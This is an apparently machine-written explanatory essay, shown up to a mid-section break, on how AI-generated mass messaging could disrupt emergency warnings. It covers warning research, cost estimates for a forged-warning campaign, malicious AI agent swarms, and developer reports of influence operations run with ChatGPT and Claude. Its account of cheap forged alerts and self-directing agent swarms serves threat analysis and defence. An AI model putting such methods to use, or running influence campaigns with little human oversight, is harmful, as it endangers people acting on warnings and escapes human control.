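# AI-generated mass messaging and the coordination of emergency response

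## How a warning becomes collective action

Emergency warnings are meant to get many people to take the right precautions at about the same time. Authorities send a warning, and the public checks it, discusses it and acts on it. People at the scene report what they see and what help they need. AI systems now make it cheap to add very large numbers of messages to that exchange, and the senders may not care whether the messages are true.

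In a hypothetical river town, the county sends an alert at six in the evening to every phone in the low-lying streets, warning that the levee may fail that night and telling residents to leave by nine on the north road. Within minutes, the same phones receive a text in the county's name that gives the south road instead. Dozens of accounts in a neighbourhood group write that the alert was only a test. In a voice recording, a man who sounds like the fire chief tells everyone to stay indoors. A resident who rings the county to ask which message is real gets a busy tone, and nobody across the street is packing a car.

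How could large numbers of automatically generated messages keep the people of such a town from protecting themselves in time? How good is the evidence that each of these ways works?

An *official warning* is a message from a body with authority to tell the public about a danger and what to do. *Protective action* is what people do to avoid harm, such as evacuating, sheltering or boiling water. A *synthetic message* is text, image, audio or video produced wholly or mainly by an AI system and presented as a communication from a person or body. *Mass messaging* means sending many messages, identical or varied, to many people or to one receiving office, with little human labour per message. Neither has to be harmful. For example, a city could use AI to write alerts in more languages. New Yorkers speak 208 languages and the city offered its alerts in 18 of them, according to *Emergency Alert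 and Warning Systems* (2018), the National Academies' review of American warning research.

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and *disinformation* is misinformation spread to deceive. The text about the south road is also a *forged warning*, because it is made to look as if it came from an official body. A *false alarm* is an official warning, issued in good faith or by mistake, that is not followed by a dangerous event.

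### Before the public hears anything

Much of what researchers know about warnings goes back to *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. It describes a warning system as three linked parts: the people and instruments that detect the hazard, the emergency managers who decide whether and how to warn, and the public, which interprets the warning and responds.

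Hazard detection is rarely precise. When Mileti and Sorensen wrote, forecasters could narrow a hurricane's landfall to about 300 miles of coast a day ahead, and about 80% of the people they warned there would escape serious effects. Forecasts are better now, but a warning early enough to be useful still goes to many people who turn out not to need it. Anyone who wants to dismiss the next warning can truthfully cite that.

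Officials then have to decide whether to issue a warning, and they can get into trouble either way. A jury awarded $16.2 million in punitive damages to 65 residents whom nobody had warned about a dioxin spill, but officials also fear liability for an evacuation that proves unnecessary. Before Hurricane Alicia hit Texas in 1983, officials in Galveston issued no evacuation warning because they thought there was too little time for everyone to leave. Officials make these decisions using incomplete and sometimes conflicting reports, so false reports can do damage before any warning goes out.

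A warning may also carry little information or fail to reach some people. Lindell and Perry (2012) point out in *The Protective Action Decision Model* that the fastest channels often carry the least information; a siren conveys almost none. They also cite the tornado that struck Saragosa, Texas, where warnings on English-language radio missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

The choice of technology also affects how easily an outsider can pose as the sender. British government trials in 2013–14 favoured ordinary text messages for emergency alerts over cell broadcast, which sends a message from phone masts to every handset in an area. *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings using simulated cell broadcast* concludes that the trials underestimated how easily people can hack or fake text messages.

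People can receive conflicting instructions even when no one is lying. Research summarized by the National Academies found that people forward alerts to friends outside the target zone, so someone who should shelter in place may receive a genuine message to evacuate. Mileti and Sorensen treat a mix of inconsistent warnings, from officials and neighbours, as typical of any emergency. AI-generated messages would add to this existing confusion.

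### What people do with a warning

Mileti and Sorensen describe a rough sequence in how the public responds to a warning. A person first has to hear it, and people often don't because they are asleep, out of the siren's range, or no longer paying attention to the television. The person then interprets the warning. One resident hears "flood" and pictures a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-deep water. Some people treat a 50% chance as a certainty, and others treat it as unlikely.

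After people understand a warning, the next step is believing that it is real and its content accurate. They then need to judge that the danger applies to them and their families, which the researchers call personalizing. People who believe a warning but think it applies to somebody else may well ignore it. People decide what to do only after these steps, and they may still not act on the decision, since something like a missing pet can delay a whole household. They also look for confirmation at every step.

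Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model (PADM) covers the same ground in more detail. Environmental cues (the sight of a funnel cloud), social cues (neighbours loading a car) and warnings start the process. People have to encounter this information, pay attention to it and understand it. What they take in then shapes how they perceive the threat, the available protective actions, and the other parties involved, such as authorities and news media, whose expertise and trustworthiness they judge. They then work through five questions. The right-hand column below applies these questions to the river town and is not part of the model.

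| Stage in the PADM | Question for the person at risk | False claim that would disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The alert was only a test |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | The water will reach only the far bank |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | There is no way out of town |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Staying indoors is safer than driving |
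| Protective action implementation | Do I have to act now? | The deadline has moved to midnight |

A person who can't answer one of the model's five questions with a clear yes or no works out what they need to know, where to get it and whether they need it right away, then returns to the question with the new information. Lindell and Perry warn that ambiguity can keep people repeating this process until it is too late to finish a protective action before the hazard arrives. Someone sending false messages can therefore cause harm without convincing people of anything, by creating enough doubt about any one of the five questions to delay them that long.

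How well people can check a warning by looking outside depends on the hazard. Tornadoes give unmistakable signs. The sea drawing back before a tsunami is easy to misread, and ionizing radiation and some toxic chemicals give no sign at all. False messages should matter most when a hazard gives no sign, because people can then check a message only against other messages.

Both models describe a loose sequence. Lindell and Perry expect few people to follow every step in order, and they note that an extremely credible source might get immediate compliance without any explanation. Mileti and Sorensen mention the teenager who evacuates for a chance to skip school and party with friends in another town. They also call their model a hypothesis, since no single study had measured all its parts together. Twenty-two years later, Lindell and Perry still wrote that it was not entirely clear what moves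 people to protect themselves. The sequence is a good guide to where a warning can fail, but it can't predict how many people will stop at each step.

### Milling

People who receive a warning usually look for confirmation before acting on it, which researchers call *milling*. The National Academies report that milling happens regardless of the type of hazard, the technology that delivers the warning or who sends it. Mileti and Sorensen found that it is most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third.

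Checking a warning before acting on it, known as milling, is also sensible, because evacuating takes money and effort, warnings are sometimes wrong, and a short alert leaves out many details a household needs, such as where to go with a dog or a grandmother on oxygen. Checking helps people understand the warning better, believe it and see that it applies to them, so it can raise the number who eventually comply. People also use milling to find out what their relatives and neighbours intend to do.

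Milling uses up time that is already short, because families usually want to be together before they leave and also need to pack. Lindell and Perry note that people who put off a hurricane evacuation often fail to allow for delays from bad weather and heavy traffic. According to *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan*, Mileti advised officials to remove delays in issuing the message, receiving it and starting to act.

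Where people mill has changed since 1990, when they picked up the telephone. When Hawaii sent out a mistaken missile alert in 2018, most people turned to social media or major news outlets, according to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*. In January 2024 the French authorities tested a tsunami alert along the Mediterranean coast, and for *A new dataset on milling time and public perception of Cell Broadcast*, Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues (2024) collected 9,446 completed questionnaires from people who had received it. The possible reactions they asked about are a fair list of how people mill today: calling someone to see whether they got the alert too, checking social networks, opening the prefecture's website, ringing the town hall, ringing the emergency services, looking around. They add that recipients might have taken the survey link for spam, although it was a genuine link in a government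 alert.

One experiment departs from the general pattern. In *A Walk in the Park?*, participants moved through a virtual city, and receiving a weather warning on an app did not affect whether they intended to look for more information, but their momentary anxiety did. The two results are compatible, because a weather app in a simulation is a mild test and Mileti and Sorensen had already found that people seek confirmation more when they feel personally at risk. The experiment suggests that people search more because they feel threatened than because a message arrives. If so, alarming false messages would lengthen the search even among people who doubt them.

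Milling is the step most exposed to false messages, because it takes people off the official channel. The county controls its own alert system but not the group chats, search results and relatives people consult. People who mill are looking for agreement between sources that seem independent, and a few hundred synthetic accounts can imitate that agreement with little effort. Real friends unintentionally make the problem worse. Residents of three Mississippi coastal counties told researchers that they trusted information from family and friends most. The National Academies observe that a familiar account makes an official alert more credible by passing it on, and can do the same for incorrect information.

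Mileti and Sorensen also wrote that warnings rarely overwhelm people with information. The usual problem was an *information void*, the period when people want facts about an event and no reliable source has yet supplied them. They were describing conditions in 1990, when few people could publish anything. People probably want information just as much today, but other sources now fill the void quickly.

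Research is fairly consistent on how officials can shorten milling. A good warning covers who is sending it, what the hazard is, exactly which places are in danger, what to do, and by when. Practitioners call this list the "Mileti Model", according to *The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti and the Future of Public Alert*. Warnings work better when they are specific, consistent, repeated often, and sent through several channels at once. No single source is credible to everyone, so Mileti and Sorensen recommend a mixed panel, such as scientists, officials, the Red Cross, and a well-known local person.

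Longer alerts also help. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that they left people less inclined to look for confirmation than shorter ones did. The study measured what people said they would do, and behaviour in a real flood may differ. American wireless alerts were limited to 90 characters until regulators raised the limit to 360. A team at START, a terrorism research consortium, found that the instruction and the time left until impact did most to help people understand an alert, believe it and decide what to do.

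A forger can copy nearly all of these features. The exception is the sender's identity, if people have some way to check it. A precise place, a firm deadline, a confident tone and steady repetition should speed up the response to a false order just as they do for a true one.

### Most people don't panic

In decades of research, disaster sociologists have seldom found the panic that officials and film-makers tend to expect from a warned public. Mileti and Sorensen list public panic among the myths that field studies contradict, along with the idea that Americans would flee their cities at the first word of a nuclear attack. They write that it is hard to convince people that a disaster is coming at all. Lindell and Perry agree that panic is rare, and add that when people respond badly, the cause is more often inadequate information than faulty thinking.

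This means the more likely harm from false messages in the river town is that half the residents are still comparing messages at half past eight while some of the others drive south. It also removes fear of panic as a common excuse for withholding a warning. If officials stay silent, the public will get its information from other people.

### Reports coming in

Emergency managers also need information from the public. Callers report fires, trapped relatives and blocked roads, and managers watch whether people are leaving so that they can repeat or change the warning. Much of this information travels over the same telephone lines that people use for milling. Mileti and Sorensen say these lines fill up after a public warning mainly because people want confirmation, so they ring friends and relatives to ask what they think of the warning and what they plan to do. Lindell and Perry describe disasters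 in which callers could not get a dial tone for hours or even days. They also describe agencies that were too busy with other calls to answer people who wanted to check a warning.

Social media gave responders a second channel for incoming reports, with eyewitnesses in places where there are no officials. The National Academies note that the volume makes useful reports hard to find, that members of the public expect a reply, and that responders struggle to tell local people from distant onlookers. Many emergency managers said they were reluctant to use these platforms, partly because they feared misinformation. These problems arise in ordinary emergencies, when nearly everyone who writes in means well. An attacker who floods the same channels during an emergency would be adding messages to a system already near capacity.

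### Epistemic security

A wider worry is that bad information could stop a whole society from dealing with a crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this through *epistemic security*, a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. It argues that a democracy can coordinate its response to a pandemic only if its members can get reliable information. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, an account of the work from CSER, the Cambridge centre where part of the team was based, explains that people are less likely to act together when they share no belief about what the crisis is or whether a proposed response would work.

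Seger and colleagues identified four sources of trouble. Hostile actors and careless ones ("blunderers") can interfere with decisions more easily than before. Abundant information leaves people with less attention for each piece of it. Closed communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them. And new technology makes it harder to judge whether a source deserves trust. They reached these themes by working with a range of professionals through six invented crises, including a global health emergency and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. This kind of organized expert judgement is a reasonable way to find weak points, but it doesn't measure how often they will fail.

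Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, repeated the exercise for the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Thirty experts worked through four new scenarios and settled on seven areas for action. One is *provenance*, a record of who issued a message and whether anyone altered it. A digital signature usually secures this record. In February 2026, Sam Stockwell of CETaS said Britain was "not currently equipped" for the threat that AI tools pose to public safety in a crisis (Think Digital Partners, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, 2026).

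This literature uses the word "panic" more freely than disaster sociologists would. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, writes that panic fills the gaps when information fails, and cites the false WhatsApp rumours of 2019 that led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. But even without panicking, a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first, and calming people down would not remove that reason.

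Set against the steps of the warning process, mass synthetic messaging could interfere at five points.

1. False calls and reports can overload the lines that bring information in, and use up the staff who have to check it.
2. Sheer volume can crowd out official information. *Crowding out* is the loss of attention to accurate information because other messages compete with it, whether or not anyone believes them.
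3. Forged warnings can send people the wrong way, or keep them at home.
4. Experience of fakes can lower trust in genuine warnings. It can also create a *liar's dividend*, the advantage gained by dismissing true evidence as fake once people know that convincing fakes exist.
5. Conflicting messages can leave people unsure what others will do. That matters wherever there is a *coordination problem*, a situation in which each person's best action depends on what enough others do. A resident may believe the county's alert completely and still wait, because an alert that everyone has received is not yet *common knowledge*, which requires that everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

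## How messages are generated and distributed at scale

Someone attacking the river town would need a text that reads like the county's, a recording that sounds like the fire chief, and dozens of accounts that seem to belong to local residents. Until recently, that meant hiring writers, someone good with audio, and people to run the accounts all evening. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do most of the writing and help run the accounts.

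*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier campaigns had to choose between bots and paid people. Bots could repeat a slogan endlessly but were poor at conversation. Paid people wrote more plausibly but were expensive and slow, and could not easily pass for many different ordinary people over long periods. The table splits a campaign into five steps and shows where LLMs, and similar tools for sound and images, change this trade-off.

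| Step | What people used to do by hand | What automation removes | What still takes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Write every post, record voices, edit pictures | Nearly all the drafting, and most of the audio and image work | Choosing a false claim that fits the situation |
| Varying and translating | Reword each copy, hire speakers of each language | Nearly all of it | Getting local details right |
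| Inventing personas | Make up biographies and keep each character consistent | Biographies, portraits, tone of voice | Keeping accounts that platforms will not remove |
| Placing | Post, email or call one message at a time | Scheduling and sending | Accounts, phone lines, and an audience |
| Adjusting | Read the replies and decide what to try next | Counting, and many of the decisions | Finding out whether anyone acted on the message |

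### From one claim to thousands of messages

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail how operators produce text in bulk. The report covers misuse of Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The agency had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalists' work, always in one fixed format so that software could publish them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes giving the same source story opposite political slants for different audiences.

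Messages in an emergency would be much shorter. The closest example is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One group asked for batches of colloquial comments, each within a short character limit, which is tedious work that a model can do easily.

The need for translation used to limit whom a sender could reach. New York's alerts covered only a fraction of the languages its residents speak. A forger could use an LLM to write warnings in many of the others, so the first warning people read in those languages might be a forged one.

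*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms usually look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. Varying the wording therefore also helps to hide a campaign, and accounts that write in different styles and post at different hours are harder to link. Some operators don't take this precaution. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination among LKM's sites, which had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

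A single audio clip can matter more than thousands of articles. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a Russian group released fake audio in which an employee of the state water company seemed to reveal that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026). Of the operations AI developers have recently exposed, this clip comes closest to a false emergency message. It took the form of a rumour from an insider, so the forgers did not have to imitate an official announcement.

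### Personas, placement and feedback

Operators post the messages under invented identities. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report posed as immigrants in the United States, including workers, students, mothers and clerks. LKM signed its articles with the names of invented journalists and backed them with comments from more than 250 accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos.

Generating and distributing messages at scale depends less on AI models than one might expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign centred on a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts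 promoting the site. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that attackers typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

Impersonating a real person is more worrying for emergencies. Anthropic found that one operator had cloned an activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. An LLM makes this much easier with many people at once, because it can keep each conversation going. People often trust family and friends most, so a message that seems to come from a relative may be more persuasive than one that seems to come from the county government.

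Automation helps least with placement, because software can't make a platform trust a new account or make a stranger read what that account posts. A campaign can post from its own accounts, publish on its own websites, send emails or text messages, place calls, or get someone with an existing audience to carry the message. Software can handle the sending. In an espionage case that Anthropic describes, AI workflows registered web domains, sent deceptive emails and monitored which targets had fallen for them, while the human operator mostly stepped in to refine the workflow.

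In the last step, operators adjust to the response, and they have begun to hand these decisions to AI too. Anthropic had earlier reported on a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when its bot accounts should comment on, like or re-share real users' posts. The Chinese operators wrote about repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. A Turkish company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had dashboards that counted the likes and views each target received. Many of those likes and views came from the company's own fake accounts, so the dashboards were a poor measure of how real Malaysians responded.

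Feedback would be quicker in an emergency, and probably cruder. An operator might see within minutes which version of the south-road message residents were repeating, but it is much harder to see whether they drove south.

### What a campaign costs

Suppose someone sends 10,000 differently worded text messages to phones in and around the river town and runs 200 accounts in local groups. The prices below are round numbers assumed for illustration. Developers bill by the token, which is a fragment of a word, and 200 tokens is enough for a short instruction and a short message.

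| Item | Assumed price | Cost with human writers | Cost with an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 messages | People: two minutes each at $15 an hour. LLM: 200 tokens each at $10 per million tokens | $5,000 | $20 |
| Sending 10,000 texts | 1 cent each | $100 | $100 |
| Obtaining 200 accounts | $1 each | $200 | $200 |
| Total | | $5,300 | $320 |

Writing takes up about 94% of the budget with human writers but only about 6% with an LLM, when accounts and delivery make up the rest. Accounts and delivery would remain the larger expense unless the LLM's price rose fifteenfold, and a further fall in its price could save the sender at most $20.

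The operators in the threat reports spent their effort on managing accounts and avoiding detection. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, each of which behaved normally for a while before joining the campaign. The Chinese operators wrote reports about backup accounts and how to hide their coordination from Facebook. Even with AI, a large campaign can need many people. An individual tied to Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT against Japan's prime minister, and OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo called the wider Chinese effort "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026).

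A convincing account takes time as well as money to set up. One created on the evening of the flood has no history, no local friends, and perhaps no way into the neighbourhood group. Dozens of accounts that could pass as neighbours would therefore have to be prepared in advance, and few people would spend months doing that to mislead one small town about one levee. Text messages and phone calls don't require an established account.

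Defenders who want to make attacks more expensive should look first at accounts and delivery, because phone companies and platforms control both, while anyone can run a capable language model on their own computer.

### Swarms

So far, a person has made each decision, or at least run the software that makes it. Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa, argued in *Science* in January 2026 that groups of AI agents could take over most of the coordination as well. An agent here is an LLM that can take actions, such as posting, and remember what it has done.

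They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents:

1. keep persistent identities and memory;
2. work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to what people reply;
4. need little human oversight;
5. can operate across several platforms.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust, but they still take the case as evidence of how much human labour limited such campaigns. It was costly and slow, and could try only so many variations. They argue that one operator with an AI swarm could run thousands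 of personas, map which communities to join, and test new versions continuously.

The central harm Schroeder and colleagues describe is *synthetic consensus*. People adjust their opinions partly to what others around them seem to think, and a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members judge independently. A swarm can imitate many independent voices that agree, which is what a resident looks for while milling. Schroeder and colleagues have elections and public debate in mind, where opinion shifts over months, but the resident of the river town needs an answer by nine o'clock and may accept one as soon as five neighbours agree on it.

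The article cites faked audio and video in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, laboratory studies in which LLMs shifted deep-seated beliefs, and research showing that generative tools can increase propaganda output without making it less credible. It also cites the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. If this tactic works only after a model is next trained, it is too slow to affect the response to a flood tonight.

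None of these examples meets the article's definition of a swarm. The thousands of autonomous personas, the millions of small tests and the gradual change in a community's norms are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messages of unknown origin. They also think some trends, such as people relying more on verified outlets, may reduce the damage.

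Whether swarms exist yet depends on the definition. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about African information systems, excludes people who use generative AI to manage many accounts, however many they have. It sorts AI-enabled influence into four levels. At the highest level, agents change their own intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. Most of the operations in the developers' reports would not count as swarms under this test, because people chose the topics and directed the work. The commercial operation in which Claude decided what the bots should do comes closest.

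Technical difficulty is probably not why so few influence campaigns are known to use swarms of AI agents. Anthropic describes computer break-ins in which teams of agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. People who run influence campaigns could use the same methods. They may have found so far that a person with a good workflow is enough, or they may be using swarms that have not been detected.

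### A simulated swarm

Real swarms are hard to study, so Olejnik and colleagues built an artificial social network and released a simulated swarm into it. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also wrote the *Science* article, so the study isn't a fully independent test of that article's argument.

Each main experiment had 10,000 simulated "civilians" and 1,000 "operators", all driven by an LLM. A manager that never posted publicly guided the operators. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the population to evaluating the results. For comparison, the researchers ran the same population without the operators or the manager. They repeated each pair of runs 13 times.

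Civilians had a score from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study. When a civilian met a relevant post, another LLM judged it and a formula changed the score:

$$\Delta = p \cdot \tau \cdot u \cdot r \cdot \lambda \cdot d \cdot \gamma$$

Here *p* is how persuasive the judge found the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* shrinks as the same post is repeated. *λ* sets how fast this attitude can change, *d* gives the direction, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. Because the factors are multiplied, even a persuasive post has no effect on a civilian who has no trust in its source.

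The operators moved all three attitudes in the intended direction. Compared with the runs without them, support for eating insects rose by 0.132 points, trust in Russia rose by 0.130, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. These shifts are small on a ten-point scale. About half of the civilians had some interaction involving an operator, and civilians passed on very little of the material.

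These results point in the expected direction, since the formula changes a civilian's score whenever a relevant post seems persuasive and comes from a source the civilian trusts to some degree. About 90% of processed exposures changed a score in the institutions experiment, compared with roughly 30% in the other. If that carried over to real people, distrust of authorities would be easier to spread than a specific new belief, which would be a problem for whoever issues warnings. But the difference may just as well reflect how the judging model rates posts about government.

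Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The ratio of operators to civilians was also high, at one to ten. No campaign could match that ratio across a country, but in a neighbourhood group of 300 people it would take 30 accounts.

### How persuasive the messages are

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys experiments on whether AI-written messages change people's minds. In some, short AI-written arguments for carbon taxes or bans on assault weapons shifted readers' opinions. In others, models argued about as persuasively as people. The survey also notes that labelling an argument as AI-generated can make it less persuasive.

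*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest test of how persuasive LLMs are on political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, covering 19 LLMs and 707 issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made.

Further training of a finished model, some of it specifically for persuasion, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. These are relative gains, so a message that would have moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15 after the best training. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less than either, contrary to a common fear. The methods worked by getting the models to include more information, but where they increased persuasiveness, they systematically reduced accuracy.

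The link between information and persuasion is the main concern in emergencies, because good warnings are specific, as the research in the previous section showed, and LLMs can supply specific details in any quantity. A false message that names a flooded underpass, a closed bridge and the time a shelter filled up may sound better informed than a cautious county official. LLMs can also produce such false details by mistake.

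However, these experiments tested political opinions and did not measure protective action under time pressure. Participants could change an answer about tax policy without giving anything up, but a resident who drives south in an emergency loses the chance to drive north. Participants also had no deadline, no neighbours to ask and no flooding to see for themselves. A chatbot can present many facts over a conversation, while a forged text message can fit only a few.

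It isn't clear whether people at risk are easier or harder to fool than study participants. They check what they hear, which should make them harder to fool than participants who have no reason to check. But few people have a settled opinion on whether a particular road is open, so a false message has less to overcome. Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure, since doubt alone can delay people.

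### Operations that developers caught

In their threat reports, OpenAI and Anthropic use the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, to rate how far campaigns spread among real audiences. A Category One campaign stayed within one community or platform, and higher categories, up to Six, indicate wider spread.

| Operation | What it produced | What reached an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
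| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Batches of short comments and cartoons, mostly on X | Little or no engagement | One |
| LKM Company (France, for hire) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little engagement from real readers | Two |
| Malaysian election platform (Turkey, for hire) | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | Two |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Social media posts for a false think tank | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low Three |
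| Radio Lengo Songo (Russia, in the Central African Republic) | Scripts, posts and briefings | Daily FM broadcasts, local news outlets | Four |
| "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Articles by at least seven invented journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia, in Latin America) | False think tank, fake audio and video | News coverage, fact-checks and official denials | Five |

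The volume of messages does not explain these ratings. LKM published thousands of articles but reached almost nobody, while the campaigns rated Four and Five got real radio stations and newspapers to carry their material. In OpenAI's own comparison, campaigns that placed stories in established media also seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

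OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the two highest-rated campaigns that OpenAI caught. Dark Clark used a lot of human labour. Its false think tank employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and who seem to have written most of its original content. The Iranian articles appeared in real outlets but often drew few comments or reactions, so even a Category Four campaign may get little response from readers.

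A rating of Five also partly reflects how officials reacted. Bolivia's government denied the water rumour, which counts as evidence of impact, though nobody knows how many people in La Paz believed the clip or filled their bathtubs. The denial was itself a burden on emergency management, since somebody had to find the clip, check the claim and write a response during a week of protests.

The reports may understate the problem. Anthropic often sees campaigns while operators are still building them, and it stopped several before they found an audience. Developers also see only what passes through their own systems. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert operations emphasizes models with downloadable weights, which operators can run on their own machines. The problem may well be growing. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a move from early experiments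 to "industrial-scale application of generative models" among attackers, though much of that concerns hacking.

Still, large output and small audiences recur across companies and countries, which supports researchers' argument that demand for misinformation, more than supply, limits how far it spreads. The evidence so far gives little support to the early fear that easily produced text alone would sway whole populations.

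The Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, so a low rating doesn't mean that a town is safe. A forged order that reached every household on six streets, and no one else, would rate near the bottom but could still do harm in a local emergency. Political campaigns also compete for attention with everything else online, whereas people who have just received an evacuation alert look for messages about it.

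### Who sends them

States appear most often in these reports, partly because developers' investigators look for them. States have the money to maintain accounts for years and the patience to build a false institution. A state that wanted to disrupt an emergency response could also time its messages to its own attack. The Russian operator behind Radio Lengo Songo had the means to do worse than publish slanted news, since the same person forged documents from the Central African Republic's gendarmerie and defence ministry. Claude refused one request from the operator, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

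Companies such as LKM sell the same service to anyone who pays. LKM's sites supported different political sides in different countries, presumably depending on who its clients were. The sale of these services makes it harder to tell who is behind a campaign, and lets people who could never build one themselves buy one.

People seeking advertising income earn money from visits, so a shocking false story about a disaster earns them as much as a true one, and they can publish it sooner because they don't check it. They have no reason to want anybody hurt or to correct the story. Hoaxers want attention or amusement and may act alone. Falling costs make the most difference to hoaxers, because states could always afford writers.

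Anthropic similarly argues that when AI reduces the labour and skill needed for each hacking attack, targets that were not worth the trouble become worth it. A small river town is one such target. A foreign government is unlikely to have a plan to exploit its levee, but a bored teenager nearby might think of one.

Some people pass on fakes because they believe them. After American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an AI-generated video of crowds filling the streets of Caracas got a million views on X. Another video of celebrating Venezuelans, which Elon Musk reposted, got 5 million. The celebrations never happened, as Brumfiel (2026) reports in *How AI-generated content increased disinformation after Maduro's removal*. The people who made the clips didn't need a network of accounts, because real users shared them with their own followers for free.

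Getting real people to forward a message is the easiest way to solve the problem of accounts and delivery. It works well in emergencies because people quickly forward warnings to protect each other. A sender who gets one frightened resident to post the south-road message in the neighbourhood group gains the use of a trusted local account without having to build one.

Some messages need to reach only one person. A false report to a county emergency line, for example, goes to whoever answers the phone, and that person is obliged to take it seriously.

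## Overloading emergency lines and the staff who check reports

People in the river town send information to the county by ringing the emergency number, calling a flood hotline, posting rescue requests on social media and sending photographs of damage. For each report, someone has to find out where the problem is, whether it is real, how urgent it is and who should go.

A false report takes up staff time whether or not anyone believes it. A call-taker who strongly suspects that a call about a child trapped in a flooded car is a hoax still has to ask questions and probably send a crew, because ignoring a real child is far worse than sending a crew for nothing. A false emergency report therefore only has to be plausible enough to need checking, whereas a political post has to persuade people to have any effect. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses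 during emergencies* says that this checking will take more time and resources as AI-generated fakes improve.

### How a few more calls cause a long queue

Call centres often plan their staffing with Erlang C, a formula that bears the name of the Danish telephone engineer Agner Krarup Erlang. It assumes that calls arrive at random, that any free call-taker answers the next one, and that callers who find everyone busy wait in a single queue. The load, *a*, is the number of calls per minute multiplied by the average length of a call, *s*. It equals the number of call-takers who are busy on average. With *c* call-takers, the chance *P* that a caller has to wait and the mean wait *W* over all callers are:

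$$P = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}} \qquad\qquad W = P\cdot\frac{s}{c-a}$$

The mean wait is the chance of having to wait, multiplied by the length of a call and divided by the number of spare call-takers.

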